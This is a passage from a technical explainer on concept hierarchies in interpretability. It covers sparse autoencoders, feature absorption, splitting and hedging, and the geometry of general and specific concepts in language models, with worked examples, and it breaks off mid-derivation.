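# Concept hierarchies in interpretability: explaining a model at several levels of detail

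## What a concept hierarchy is and what it does for an explanation

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, with food above fruit, and fruit above apple and pear. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a neural network computes, and it needs such hierarchies because its methods now produce more concepts than anyone can read. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) extracted 16 million candidate concepts from the language model GPT-4. A flat list of that length does not explain the model. With a hierarchy, a person who wants to know why a model gave some answer can start at a general concept such as "food" and move to more specific ones only where the detail matters.

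Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a definition from psychology, in which a concept is the label of a set of things with something in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, say the field has no precise definition and define a concept as the set itself, without the label. Their definition fits how researchers work. To find out what a part of a network responds to, they read the inputs that activate it most strongly, then look for a name. For practical purposes, then, a concept is a property that a set of inputs share and that a person can name.

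### From activations to features

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers, called the activation, at every layer. A single number in this list usually responds to several unrelated things, and a concept is usually spread over many numbers. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) summarises the common explanation, superposition, in which the model encodes more concepts than its activation has numbers, so the concepts have to share them. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list.

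A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this sharing. It works on the activations of a finished model and leaves the model alone. (Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, have named concepts built into the classifier.) In its basic form, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, an SAE consists of two formulas and a training objective:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

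x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder matrix E turns it into one score per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The result, z, gives the strength of each feature on this input. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's decoder direction, and x̂ adds up those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂. The second part adds up the strengths and multiplies them by a constant λ, which penalizes every feature that fires. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the loss is low over many activations, without using any labels for what the features should mean.

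A small example shows the trade-off between the two parts of the loss. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and for the word "apple" in "a green apple" they are (2, 0.5). The dictionary has three features with decoder directions (1, 0) for fruit, (0, 1) for green and (−0.6, 0.8) for bread. The encoder uses the same three directions, with no offsets. The scores are 2 for fruit, 0.5 for green and −0.8 for bread, which ReLU sets to zero. If fruit and green both fire, the reconstruction is exact. If only fruit fires, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is 0.25. With the strengths fixed at these values, the loss is 2.5λ for two features and 0.25 + 2λ for one. When λ exceeds 0.5, leaving green out of the explanation gives the lower loss, because including it would add a penalty of 0.5λ and remove an error of only 0.25.

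Instead of using λ, many SAEs keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero, which lets the researcher directly choose L0, the number of features active on one input. Both methods trade reconstruction accuracy for sparsity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states this for the penalty version, where a higher λ gives a sparser representation with more reconstruction error.

A dictionary can score well on both counts and still not be worth reading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE allowed one feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding a separate entry for every possible activation, but it would have no structure. Names can mislead too. Gao and colleagues also describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" was too broad for this narrow feature, but it got a high score on an automatic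 test because the test mostly rewarded coverage. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and insist on separating whether a feature's description predicts when it fires, whether the model uses the feature in its computation, and whether the feature is useful for some task. Even a hierarchy of correctly named features could contain features that the model does not use.

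### Parents and children

Grandien and colleagues define a parent as a concept that represents a general property of the inputs, and a child as one that represents a more specific property within the parent's scope. When the child is present, the parent normally is too. If concepts are sets, the child is a subset of the parent, as pictures of apples are a subset of pictures of fruit.

Features do not nest as easily as sets do. In a trained SAE, the general feature may fail to fire exactly where a specific one fires, which researchers call absorption. Geometry also limits nesting. A ReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so one feature can separate a concept from the rest only if a flat boundary can pass between them, as Zhang and colleagues prove. If pears and plums surround the apples in activation space, no single feature isolates "apple" within "fruit". Several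 features together might, provided no other fruit lies among the apples.

The links in a concept hierarchy are mainly of two kinds, is-a and part-whole. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, which describes a database that connects English word meanings, use sentence frames to test for each kind. "An apple is a kind of fruit" identifies an is-a link, and "a core is a part of an apple" identifies a part-whole link. Is-a links can be chained, and each concept inherits the properties of the concepts above it, so whatever is true of all fruit is true of apples. Part-whole links chain less reliably. For example, a handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, but "the handle is a part of the house" sounds wrong.

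Grandien and colleagues allow both kinds in one hierarchy, so "sport" can be the parent of "tennis" and "tennis" the parent of "tennis racket". This is reasonable for pictures, where rackets and tennis appear together, but it means a coarser explanation can be false when the finer one is true. A true statement about an apple stays true if "apple" is replaced with "food", but replacing "racket" with "tennis" can make it false, since the racket may be for squash.

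A hierarchy is a tree if every child has exactly one parent, but real concepts often have more than one. In Miller and colleagues' example, a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. The running example also has two parents. Stanford's entry for *apple*, in a knowledge base of objects that uses WordNet's meanings, lists "edible fruit" and "pome" (the botanical group that includes pears). "Edible fruit" leads through "produce" to "food", while "pome" leads through "fruit" in the botanical sense to "plant part". Which way to generalise depends on whether the question is about cooking or about plants.

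The usual structure is therefore a directed acyclic graph, in which links run from parent to child and never loop back, and a child can have several parents. Grandien and colleagues also remove shortcuts, so if food links to fruit and fruit links to apple, there is no separate link from food to apple. A tree is enough for the sums that follow.

### An explanation as a cut

Suppose a hierarchy has food at the top, with fruit and vegetable below it. Apple and pear are below fruit, and carrot and leek are below vegetable. Explaining something at a chosen level of detail means picking a set of concepts that covers each of the four bottom ones exactly once. Such a set is called a cut through the tree, and it can include concepts at different depths. In *Generalizing Case Frames Using a Thesaurus and the MDL Principle*, Li and Abe used cuts of this kind to summarise which nouns go with a verb.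 One of their cuts keeps birds as a single class but lists insects individually.

Suppose the four bottom concepts contribute to one output of a model: apple +0.8, pear −0.6, carrot +0.2 and leek +0.1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a group's natural contribution as the sum of its members' contributions, because the groups then add up to the same total as their parts. This tree has five cuts.

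| Cut | Contributions | Entries | Total | Total ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| fruit, vegetable | +0.2, +0.3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| fruit, carrot, leek | +0.2, +0.2, +0.1 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| apple, pear, vegetable | +0.8, −0.6, +0.3 | 3 | +0.5 | 1.7 |
| apple, pear, carrot, leek | +0.8, −0.6, +0.2, +0.1 | 4 | +0.5 | 1.7 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but "fruit +0.2" hides two large opposing effects. It also makes vegetables look more important than fruit, although apple has the largest effect of all. Someone relying on the second row would not expect the output to fall by 0.8 when "apple" is suppressed, as it does if the contributions simply add. How much a short account hides depends on which concepts it merges. Of the two cuts with three entries, one shows the opposing effects within fruit, while the other merges them and lists carrots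 and leeks separately.

It is hard to say how often this happens in real models. *ADAG* (2026), a method for grouping features automatically, reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions, and penalises groups that mix them. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computation in image generators, sums each feature's contributions across all the positions where it occurs. Its graphs have around ten thousand nodes before this step. The paper acknowledges that summing could hide structure, but did not find this to be the main limitation in the cases it analysed. The two findings are compatible because ADAG merges different features, while DifFRACT merges occurrences of the same feature, which one would expect to push the output in opposite directions less often.

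Effects can cancel in the same way when they are averaged over many inputs, so AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024), a method for finding the parts of a model that matter to a behaviour, takes absolute values before averaging. This keeps large effects visible but loses their direction. A simple remedy for a single group is to report both the net effect and the total size of the effects, such as +0.2 and 1.4 for the fruit group.

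A concept with two parents can be counted twice. If apple sits under both "edible fruit" and "pome", and both appear in the explanation, its +0.8 goes into both sums, and the groups no longer add up to the total. Correcting this requires assigning apple to a single parent or rescaling the sums.

### Short accounts and complete ones

Trying every cut and keeping the best is practical only for small trees, because the number of cuts grows so quickly with depth. A tree in which every concept has two children has 5 cuts at three levels, 26 at four, 677 at five and 458,330 at six, by the formula in *Thematic Annotation*, which picks cuts to summarise documents. Li and Abe avoid this search by working from the bottom up. At each concept, they compare the best account of its children with the concept alone, and merge the children if the concept alone gives a shorter description.

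Their measure quantifies the trade-off by adding the bits needed to write down the summary to the bits needed to write down the data given the summary. The best cut has the smallest total. A lower cut makes the summary longer but fits the data better. In their example, the ten observed subjects of the verb "fly" are eight birds and two bees. The total is 29.19 bits when every noun is listed separately, 28.07 with the single class "animal", and 28.05 with the pair "bird, insect". The margin is tiny, and different data could move the best cut up or down. The measure would need to change before it could be used to explain a network, because it treats all misfit alike, whereas a person checking a model for one particular fault cares a lot about some details and not at all about others.

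People may also prefer a particular level of a hierarchy. Miller and colleagues describe a "basic level" in the middle of many hierarchies, where people can list many distinguishing properties for each concept. People can give only brief, general properties for concepts above that level, and can add little for concepts below it. The evidence comes largely from names of concrete objects, so it applies better to concepts like apples than to grammatical features.

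Even the most detailed level of a feature hierarchy explains a model incompletely, because it contains only the features in the SAE's dictionary, and the dictionary misses part of the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

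### Three things called "level"

Papers on this subject use "level" for three different things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

Abstraction is how general a concept is. Fruit is more abstract than apple whatever tool found them.

Dictionary size is the number of features in an SAE. Gao and colleagues observe that features become sparser and more specific as dictionaries grow, so smaller dictionaries tend to have more abstract features. But a small dictionary may include a feature for one very common phrase, and a large one may still have a feature for food in general. Calling a small dictionary "the coarse level" is therefore a claim that has to be checked against its features.

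Grouping steps sets the level of detail for the computation rather than for the concepts. Kramár and colleagues note that how detailed an account of a model's behaviour is depends on the choice of units. One can treat a whole layer as a single unit, or treat every neuron at every position as a separate unit, which gives 2.7 billion units for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Between these extremes, researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. A grouping can combine many steps under a narrow concept. For example, a single box labelled "recognises green apples" may stand for hundreds of operations spread over many layers.

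## How language models represent general and specific concepts

The hierarchies described so far, WordNet and the invented tree of fruit and vegetables, were made by people. If a model's own vectors had no such order, a hierarchical explanation would impose one on them. Researchers have therefore looked for hierarchy in trained models before applying any method that could introduce it. They find that the vector for a specific concept is roughly the vector for the general concept plus another vector at a right angle to it, but they disagree about what this pattern means.

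### Angles between concepts

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity divides it by the two lengths, so that only the angle counts:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle (orthogonal vectors), and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a model has the vectors fruit = (1, 0), apple = (1, 1) and pear = (1, −1). The cosine between fruit and apple is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The step from fruit to apple is apple − fruit = (0, 1). Its dot product with fruit is 0, so the apple vector is the fruit vector plus a part orthogonal to it.

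Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived this arrangement from what a concept's vector should do. At its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. A higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the words "apple" and "pear" have the vectors above. Adding the fruit vector to the final activation raises both scores by 1, so both words become more likely relative to unrelated words like "bus", and the odds between them stay the same. If the fruit vector were (1, 0.5) instead, the scores would rise by 1.5 and 0.5, and the odds of "apple" over "pear" would grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the vector would represent a mixture of fruit and apple.

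Park and colleagues therefore require a general concept's vector to raise the probability of the concept while leaving the odds among its special cases alone. They prove that if such vectors exist, every parent p and child c satisfy

p · (c − p) = 0

They call this hierarchical orthogonality. Successive steps down a chain, such as from food to fruit and from fruit to apple, must also be orthogonal to each other. They expect a trained model to meet these conditions only approximately.

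The angles between directions affect what models output. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as ugly–beautiful and hard–soft, and added them to the activations of words inside two Llama models. Shifting a word's activation along one direction also changed the model's ratings of that word on the other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. These scales do not form a hierarchy, but the experiment shows the kind of side effect that a right angle between directions would prevent.

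### The WordNet test

To test the prediction on many parent–child pairs that they had not chosen themselves, Park and colleagues used WordNet. For each WordNet entry, they collected all the words at or below it, so "animal" includes "dog". They kept entries with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They then whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them to have equal spread in every direction, and estimated a vector for each concept along which the concept's words all have about the same high value. The cosine between the parent's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to zero. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

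This result is partly due to arithmetic. For any two vectors of equal length, the step from their average to either one is at a right angle to the average, even if they represent unrelated words like "apple" and "bus". A concept's estimated vector is close to the average of its words' vectors, and the parent's words include the child's, so some orthogonality is expected whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues checked for this by assigning the vectors to words at random, and the right angles remained. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This is probably because the real vectors for animal words share a component, so two samples of them have similar averages, while the average of random vectors depends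 heavily on which ones are drawn.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality is "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". It reports the same right angles for categories filled with random objects, for joy and sadness (which one would expect to point in opposite directions), and for untrained unembedding vectors. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 entries, and whitening pushes vectors further apart.

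The argument includes an example in which the theorem holds even though the categories are meaningless. A made-up language has six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space, and whitening puts their vectors at right angles to each other. Tokens a, b and c are called "bleggs", and a alone is called a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, its dot products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so the difference between the lant and blegg vectors is orthogonal to the blegg vector. The original version uses the sum of the three, for which the two dot products differ, but Park and colleagues' definition requires the average.

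This objection makes the right angle itself much weaker evidence. It does not explain the gap between real and shuffled vectors in the 70% test, where −0.2 is about ten times the chance level of 0.02. It also does not affect another result from Park and colleagues, who estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The unseen words scored near 1, as the theory predicts, and random words scored near 0. With shuffled vectors, the unseen words also scored near 0. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors, and shuffling removed the similarity. These two results are better evidence than the right angle that the unembedding vectors encode general concepts, because averaging alone does not produce them.

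Park and colleagues found these right angles only after whitening, so the finding depends on the choice of coordinates. That choice is legitimate because whitening leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged if the final activations are transformed to match.

Many WordNet entries have several parents, as "apple" does, and Park and colleagues used only one parent for each when computing the steps. A test built this way can show that a model's vectors agree with one human classification, but not that the model has no other classification or that it would group apples with food rather than with plant parts.

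### Where the pattern comes from

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the geometry has a simpler origin in which words occur together. Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. In English Wikipedia, they measured how much more often pairs of words occur near each other than expected by chance. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between the words. In their fitted curve, each extra link reduces it to about 29% of its previous value.

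That is enough to produce a hierarchy in the vectors. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it, places words according to such statistics. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, largest first. Take apple, pear, carrot and leek, and suppose the similarity is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two words of the same kind, and 0.1 for a fruit with a vegetable. The components are then:

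| Component | apple | pear | carrot | leek | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common to all | + | + | + | + | 1.6 |
| fruit against vegetable | + | + | − | − | 1.2 |
| apple against pear | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| carrot against leek | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.6 |

The second component, the coarse split, has size 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. It is larger than the two components below it only because words of the same kind are more similar than words of different kinds. If every pair had a similarity of 0.4, all three would have size 0.6.

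Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for symmetric trees of any depth if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The first component depends only on a word's depth in the tree, the next separates the main branches, and later ones separate smaller and smaller branches. Word vectors with few entries can keep only the largest components, so they lose the fine distinctions first.

To test this, they sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 under each of 21 top-level concepts, and compared the predicted components with the measured ones. They used only words that are single tokens in Gemma and have one clear sense. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels. The match also held under a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 words within each tree. The match did not depend on whitening,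 so the objection to Park and colleagues' right angles is weaker here.

Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on them. The cosine between the parent and the step to the child was again close to zero but not exactly zero, even though these vectors contained no noise. Word statistics would therefore produce approximate orthogonality even if the model had no special mechanism for general and specific concepts, and there is no reason to treat small departures from it as errors.

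The co-occurrence account may not cover everything in a language model. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared concept vectors across models and report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully explain the similarities between them. They did not test hierarchies, so their result limits the account without contradicting it.

### Measurements across layers

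Each token has one fixed unembedding vector, which the model uses in its last step. Most interpretability work concerns earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that an analysis limited to single tokens leaves out many concepts, such as "Babe Ruth" as a child of "baseball player".

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the pattern at every layer of 44 models, 25 that process images and 19 that process text (including Llama, Gemma and Mistral models). They used concepts found in both ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled pictures, and a list of common words, and took parents and siblings from WordNet. Each concept's vector was an average over its members, after whitening. As a control, they replaced the parent with a random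 unrelated concept.

| Average cosine between | True parent | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| step from parent to child, and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| steps from parent to two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The first row shows that children share a great deal with their parents, and Shang and colleagues found the same pattern at every layer. The second row shows the near-right angle. Its control is weaker than it looks, because any two orthogonal vectors of equal length give −0.71. It confirms that a child resembles its parent more than it resembles a random concept, but it does not rule out the averaging effect that Park and colleagues found with their shuffled vectors. The numbers are compatible with that effect. A cosine of 0.72 together with a right angle implies that the parent's vector is about 0.72 times as long as the child's, and averages over more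 varied things tend to be shorter. Four siblings spread evenly around their average would give −0.33 in the third row, close to the measured −0.30.

The zero is also an average over many pairs. Individual pairs fall on both sides of zero in the four models for which Shang and colleagues show the full spread, so a method that assumes an exact right angle for a particular pair, such as fruit and apple, could be wrong about that pair.

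Nava and Wyart found a much weaker signal in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in the unembedding vectors. Both results can be right because Nava and Wyart fed the models isolated words, did not whiten the activations, and tested whether whole 15-word trees split in the right order, which is a harder test than an average over parent–child pairs.

Representing each concept with a single vector is a simplification. Hu and colleagues put about 1,000 words into sentences that drew attention to their category, their sensory properties or a typical situation, and measured how far each word's activation moved from its position in a neutral sentence. Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. "Apple" may therefore sit in a different position relative to "fruit" in a sentence about taste than in one about botany,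 and averaging the two positions into one vector hides the difference.

### Whether the model uses the general concept

None of these measurements shows that a model computes with the concept "fruit" when it processes the word "apple". Word2vec vectors have the same coarse-to-fine order, even though word2vec does no reasoning with them. The order could be useful to a language model, or it could be a by-product of the statistics of its training text.

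Park and colleagues ran an intervention, but it does not settle the matter. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. At the last layer, such a change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors. It is the same for every input and involves no later computation, so the experiment restates the geometry in terms of scores. The −0.06 is also an average, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of words.

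Better evidence would come from changing a general concept in an earlier layer and checking whether later layers respond as they would to a real change of concept. Such causal tests are part of judging whether a coarse account is good enough.

The geometry helps people design dictionaries even if the model doesn't use it. Park and colleagues point out that separate vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap so heavily that they are hard to tell apart, and suggest storing "animal" together with the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird". Two SAE designs build on this idea: H-SAE, which has explicit parent and child features, and Matching Pursuit SAEs, which keep one flat dictionary but pick features one at a time to fit what is still unexplained. In the two-number example, a dictionary can write "apple" as one feature, (1, 1), or as two, fruit (1, 0) and a step (0, 1). Both reconstruct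 the activation perfectly, but the single-feature explanation omits "fruit".

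## How a flat list of features loses the general concepts

Training rewards an ordinary SAE for using fewer features, which favors storing "apple" as one direction rather than as fruit plus a step. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specific directions. When researchers enlarge an SAE to get more detail, they therefore gain finer features but lose some of the old general ones, and other general features stop firing on part of what they used to cover.

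### Splitting, absorption and composition

Splitting replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A small dictionary may have a feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has features for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation. In absorption, the general feature remains but does not fire on inputs where a more specific feature fires. Composition merges two independent concepts into one feature, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

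A clean split is fairly harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe it using sets, with the specific features dividing the general feature's inputs almost without overlap. Anyone who knows which features belong together can recover the general concept by grouping them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks intact.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 features, on a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the 300-feature SAE, one feature fires on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-feature SAE has a similar feature, but it does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now has its own feature. A person who reads the inputs that activate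 the general feature most strongly would still call it "female words". If they then saw that it did not fire on "Lily", they might wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a girl's name.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered and named the problem using a task with a known answer, identifying the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from this activation whether the word began with that letter. Then they searched public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe.

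In one SAE on layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it fires on every S word and nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. The cosine between its decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's score for the right letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect vanished when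 they removed the S component from feature 1085 before setting it to zero. Unlike the angles between word vectors, this experiment shows that the model's answer depends on the general concept, even though the concept isn't in the feature where a person would look for it.

To measure how common this is, they counted the words where the probe was right, none of the letter's main features were active, and a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect. The share of such words rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several features together represent the letter, or in which the general feature only weakens, which they call partial absorption. The method also fails after layer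 17, because the model has moved the letter information to another position.

Bussmann and colleagues later applied the same method to a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40 and found an absorption rate of 0.49. Matryoshka training, which fits nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduced the rate to 0.05.

Adjusting the sparsity does not solve the problem, because no setting did as well as the probes. The letter features in very sparse SAEs seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, while those in less sparse SAEs missed fewer right words but fired on more wrong ones.

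Some of the divisions Chanin and colleagues found were ordinary splits. One SAE had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They do not count this as a fault, since either one feature or two may be more useful depending on the question. They detected splits by checking whether a classifier using two features did much better than one using only the best single feature.

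### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Suppose fruit appears in 10% of inputs and apple in 2%, so the other 8% contain some other fruit. Let f be the fruit direction and a the step from fruit to apple, both of length 1 and at a right angle. For simplicity, every other fruit has the activation f, and apple has f + a. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these inputs exactly:

| Decoder directions | Active on other fruit (8%) | Active on apple (2%) | Active features per input |
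|---|---|---|---|
| f and a | f | f and a | 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.12 |
| f and f + a | f | f + a | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |

The second dictionary is sparser and no less accurate, so it has the lower loss. Its fruit feature has become "fruit except apple".

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move gradually from the first dictionary to the second, with the penalty falling all the way. Let δ be the share of the fruit direction that the apple feature has taken over, from 0 to 1. The fruit feature's encoder direction becomes f − δa, so on apple it fires with strength 1 − δ. The apple feature fires with strength 1, and its decoder direction is a + δf. Together they give

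(1 − δ)f + (a + δf) = f + a

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. The sum of the strengths, averaged over inputs, is 0.08 + 0.02(2 − δ) = 0.12 − 0.02δ, which falls as δ grows.

This calculation lets the apple feature's decoder direction grow longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making directions long and strengths small. With a fixed length, the fully merged apple feature must fire at strength √2 (about 1.41), and the penalty is 0.108 instead of 0.10. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 0.012 instead of 0.02. SAEs that keep only the k largest scores have no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees a place among the k that another feature can use to lower the error. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained such an SAE on artificial data.

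Splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose five kinds of fruit, each appearing in 2% of inputs, make up all the fruit in the data. A general fruit feature plus five features for what distinguishes each kind would average 0.20 active features per input. If each kind instead has one feature that also includes the general fruit concept, the average falls to 0.10. The separate fruit feature then never fires, so training can use its place for something else. When every child has absorbed the parent in this way, only the split features remain.

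Combining features can also reduce how many are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of shapes that can be circles, squares or triangles and red, green or blue. A dictionary of six features can describe them all, with one colour and one shape active each time. A dictionary of nine can instead have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser because only one feature is active each time, but it has no feature for blue in general.

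Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a rule that covers these cases. In a dictionary that minimises the loss, no feature turns on only while another is active. An SAE that minimises its loss therefore cannot keep both "fruit" and "step to apple", whatever the model does, because the step never occurs without fruit. In a larger SAE, for example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into features for digits, letters and encoded characters. Dorrell argues that such splits are not evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy, and also shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, features narrow until each direction in the data has its own.

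*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) helps explain why absorption persists even when researchers train carefully. It considers a dictionary with one feature for Border Collies and another for three other dog breeds, and proves that hierarchies produce patterns like this at partial minima. Training can get stuck at these points, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss.

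Training may not find the lowest-loss solutions that the theorems describe, though. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations, each a list of 64 numbers, built from a set of 256 known concepts. In most settings, some of the concepts formed parent–child pairs. No SAE recovered all the concepts, and none had a feature that merged two of them in the way theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the share of features they activated was 10 to 28 times what the data required. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method also produced neither full recovery nor the predicted merging.

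This was a harder problem than the ones in which absorption appears clearly. Up to about eight concepts were active at once in 64 numbers, whereas Chanin and colleagues used four concepts in 50 numbers. Still, the result means that the sparsity argument explains why absorption is advantageous but not how often it happens. Evidence for how often it happens has to come from SAEs trained on real models, as in the first-letter experiments.

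### Why a smaller dictionary does not help

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but looking for general concepts in a small dictionary has a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when an SAE has too few features for the concepts in the data, it mixes related concepts together, which they call hedging.

If only one feature is allowed for the same fruit data, a feature with direction f reconstructs other fruit perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on apple, for an average of 0.02 over all inputs. Tilting the direction to f + 0.24a raises the error on other fruit to 0.05 but lowers the error on apple to 0.55, and the average falls to about 0.015. The best single feature is therefore mostly fruit with some apple mixed in. In an experiment with the same proportions, Chanin and colleagues found that the learned feature contained about a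 quarter as much of the child as of the parent, which agrees with this calculation. A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the mixture, because the mixed feature fires on the same inputs as a pure one.

The reconstruction error causes hedging, which adds some of the apple direction to the general fruit feature's encoder direction. The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which subtracts some of the apple direction instead.

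To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a finished SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of missing concepts, they should lose those parts once the new features represent the concepts. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features. The effect was much larger at 4,096 features and below, but it didn't reach zero at any size. In a separate case, they added one feature, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link style sheets and other files. Apparently, this general feature had contained part of the concept of a style sheet link, its most common special case.

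A small dictionary therefore doesn't supply clean general concepts that a larger one refines. Suppressing the small dictionary's fruit feature to see what the model does without the concept of fruit also suppresses part of what distinguishes apples from other fruit.

### When children collapse into their parent

A hierarchy can also lose its specific level. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when representing several children by their parent alone becomes more efficient, so that "fruit" replaces "apple" and "pear". They call this "absorption" too, but the first-letter experiments found the reverse, with the specific "short" replacing the general "starts with S".

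Let v be the parent's direction, with length 1. Each child's direction is v + αr, where r is the child's own direction, also of length 1, and α sets how much the child differs from the parent. The r directions are at right angles to v and to each other. If k children are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, which is kv plus α times the sum of their r directions. Suppose each active feature adds a penalty of λ, regardless of its strength.

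A dictionary of children uses k features and makes no error, so its cost is λk. A dictionary with only the parent uses one feature at strength k. It misses k pieces at right angles to each other, each with a squared length of α², so its cost is λ + α²k. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

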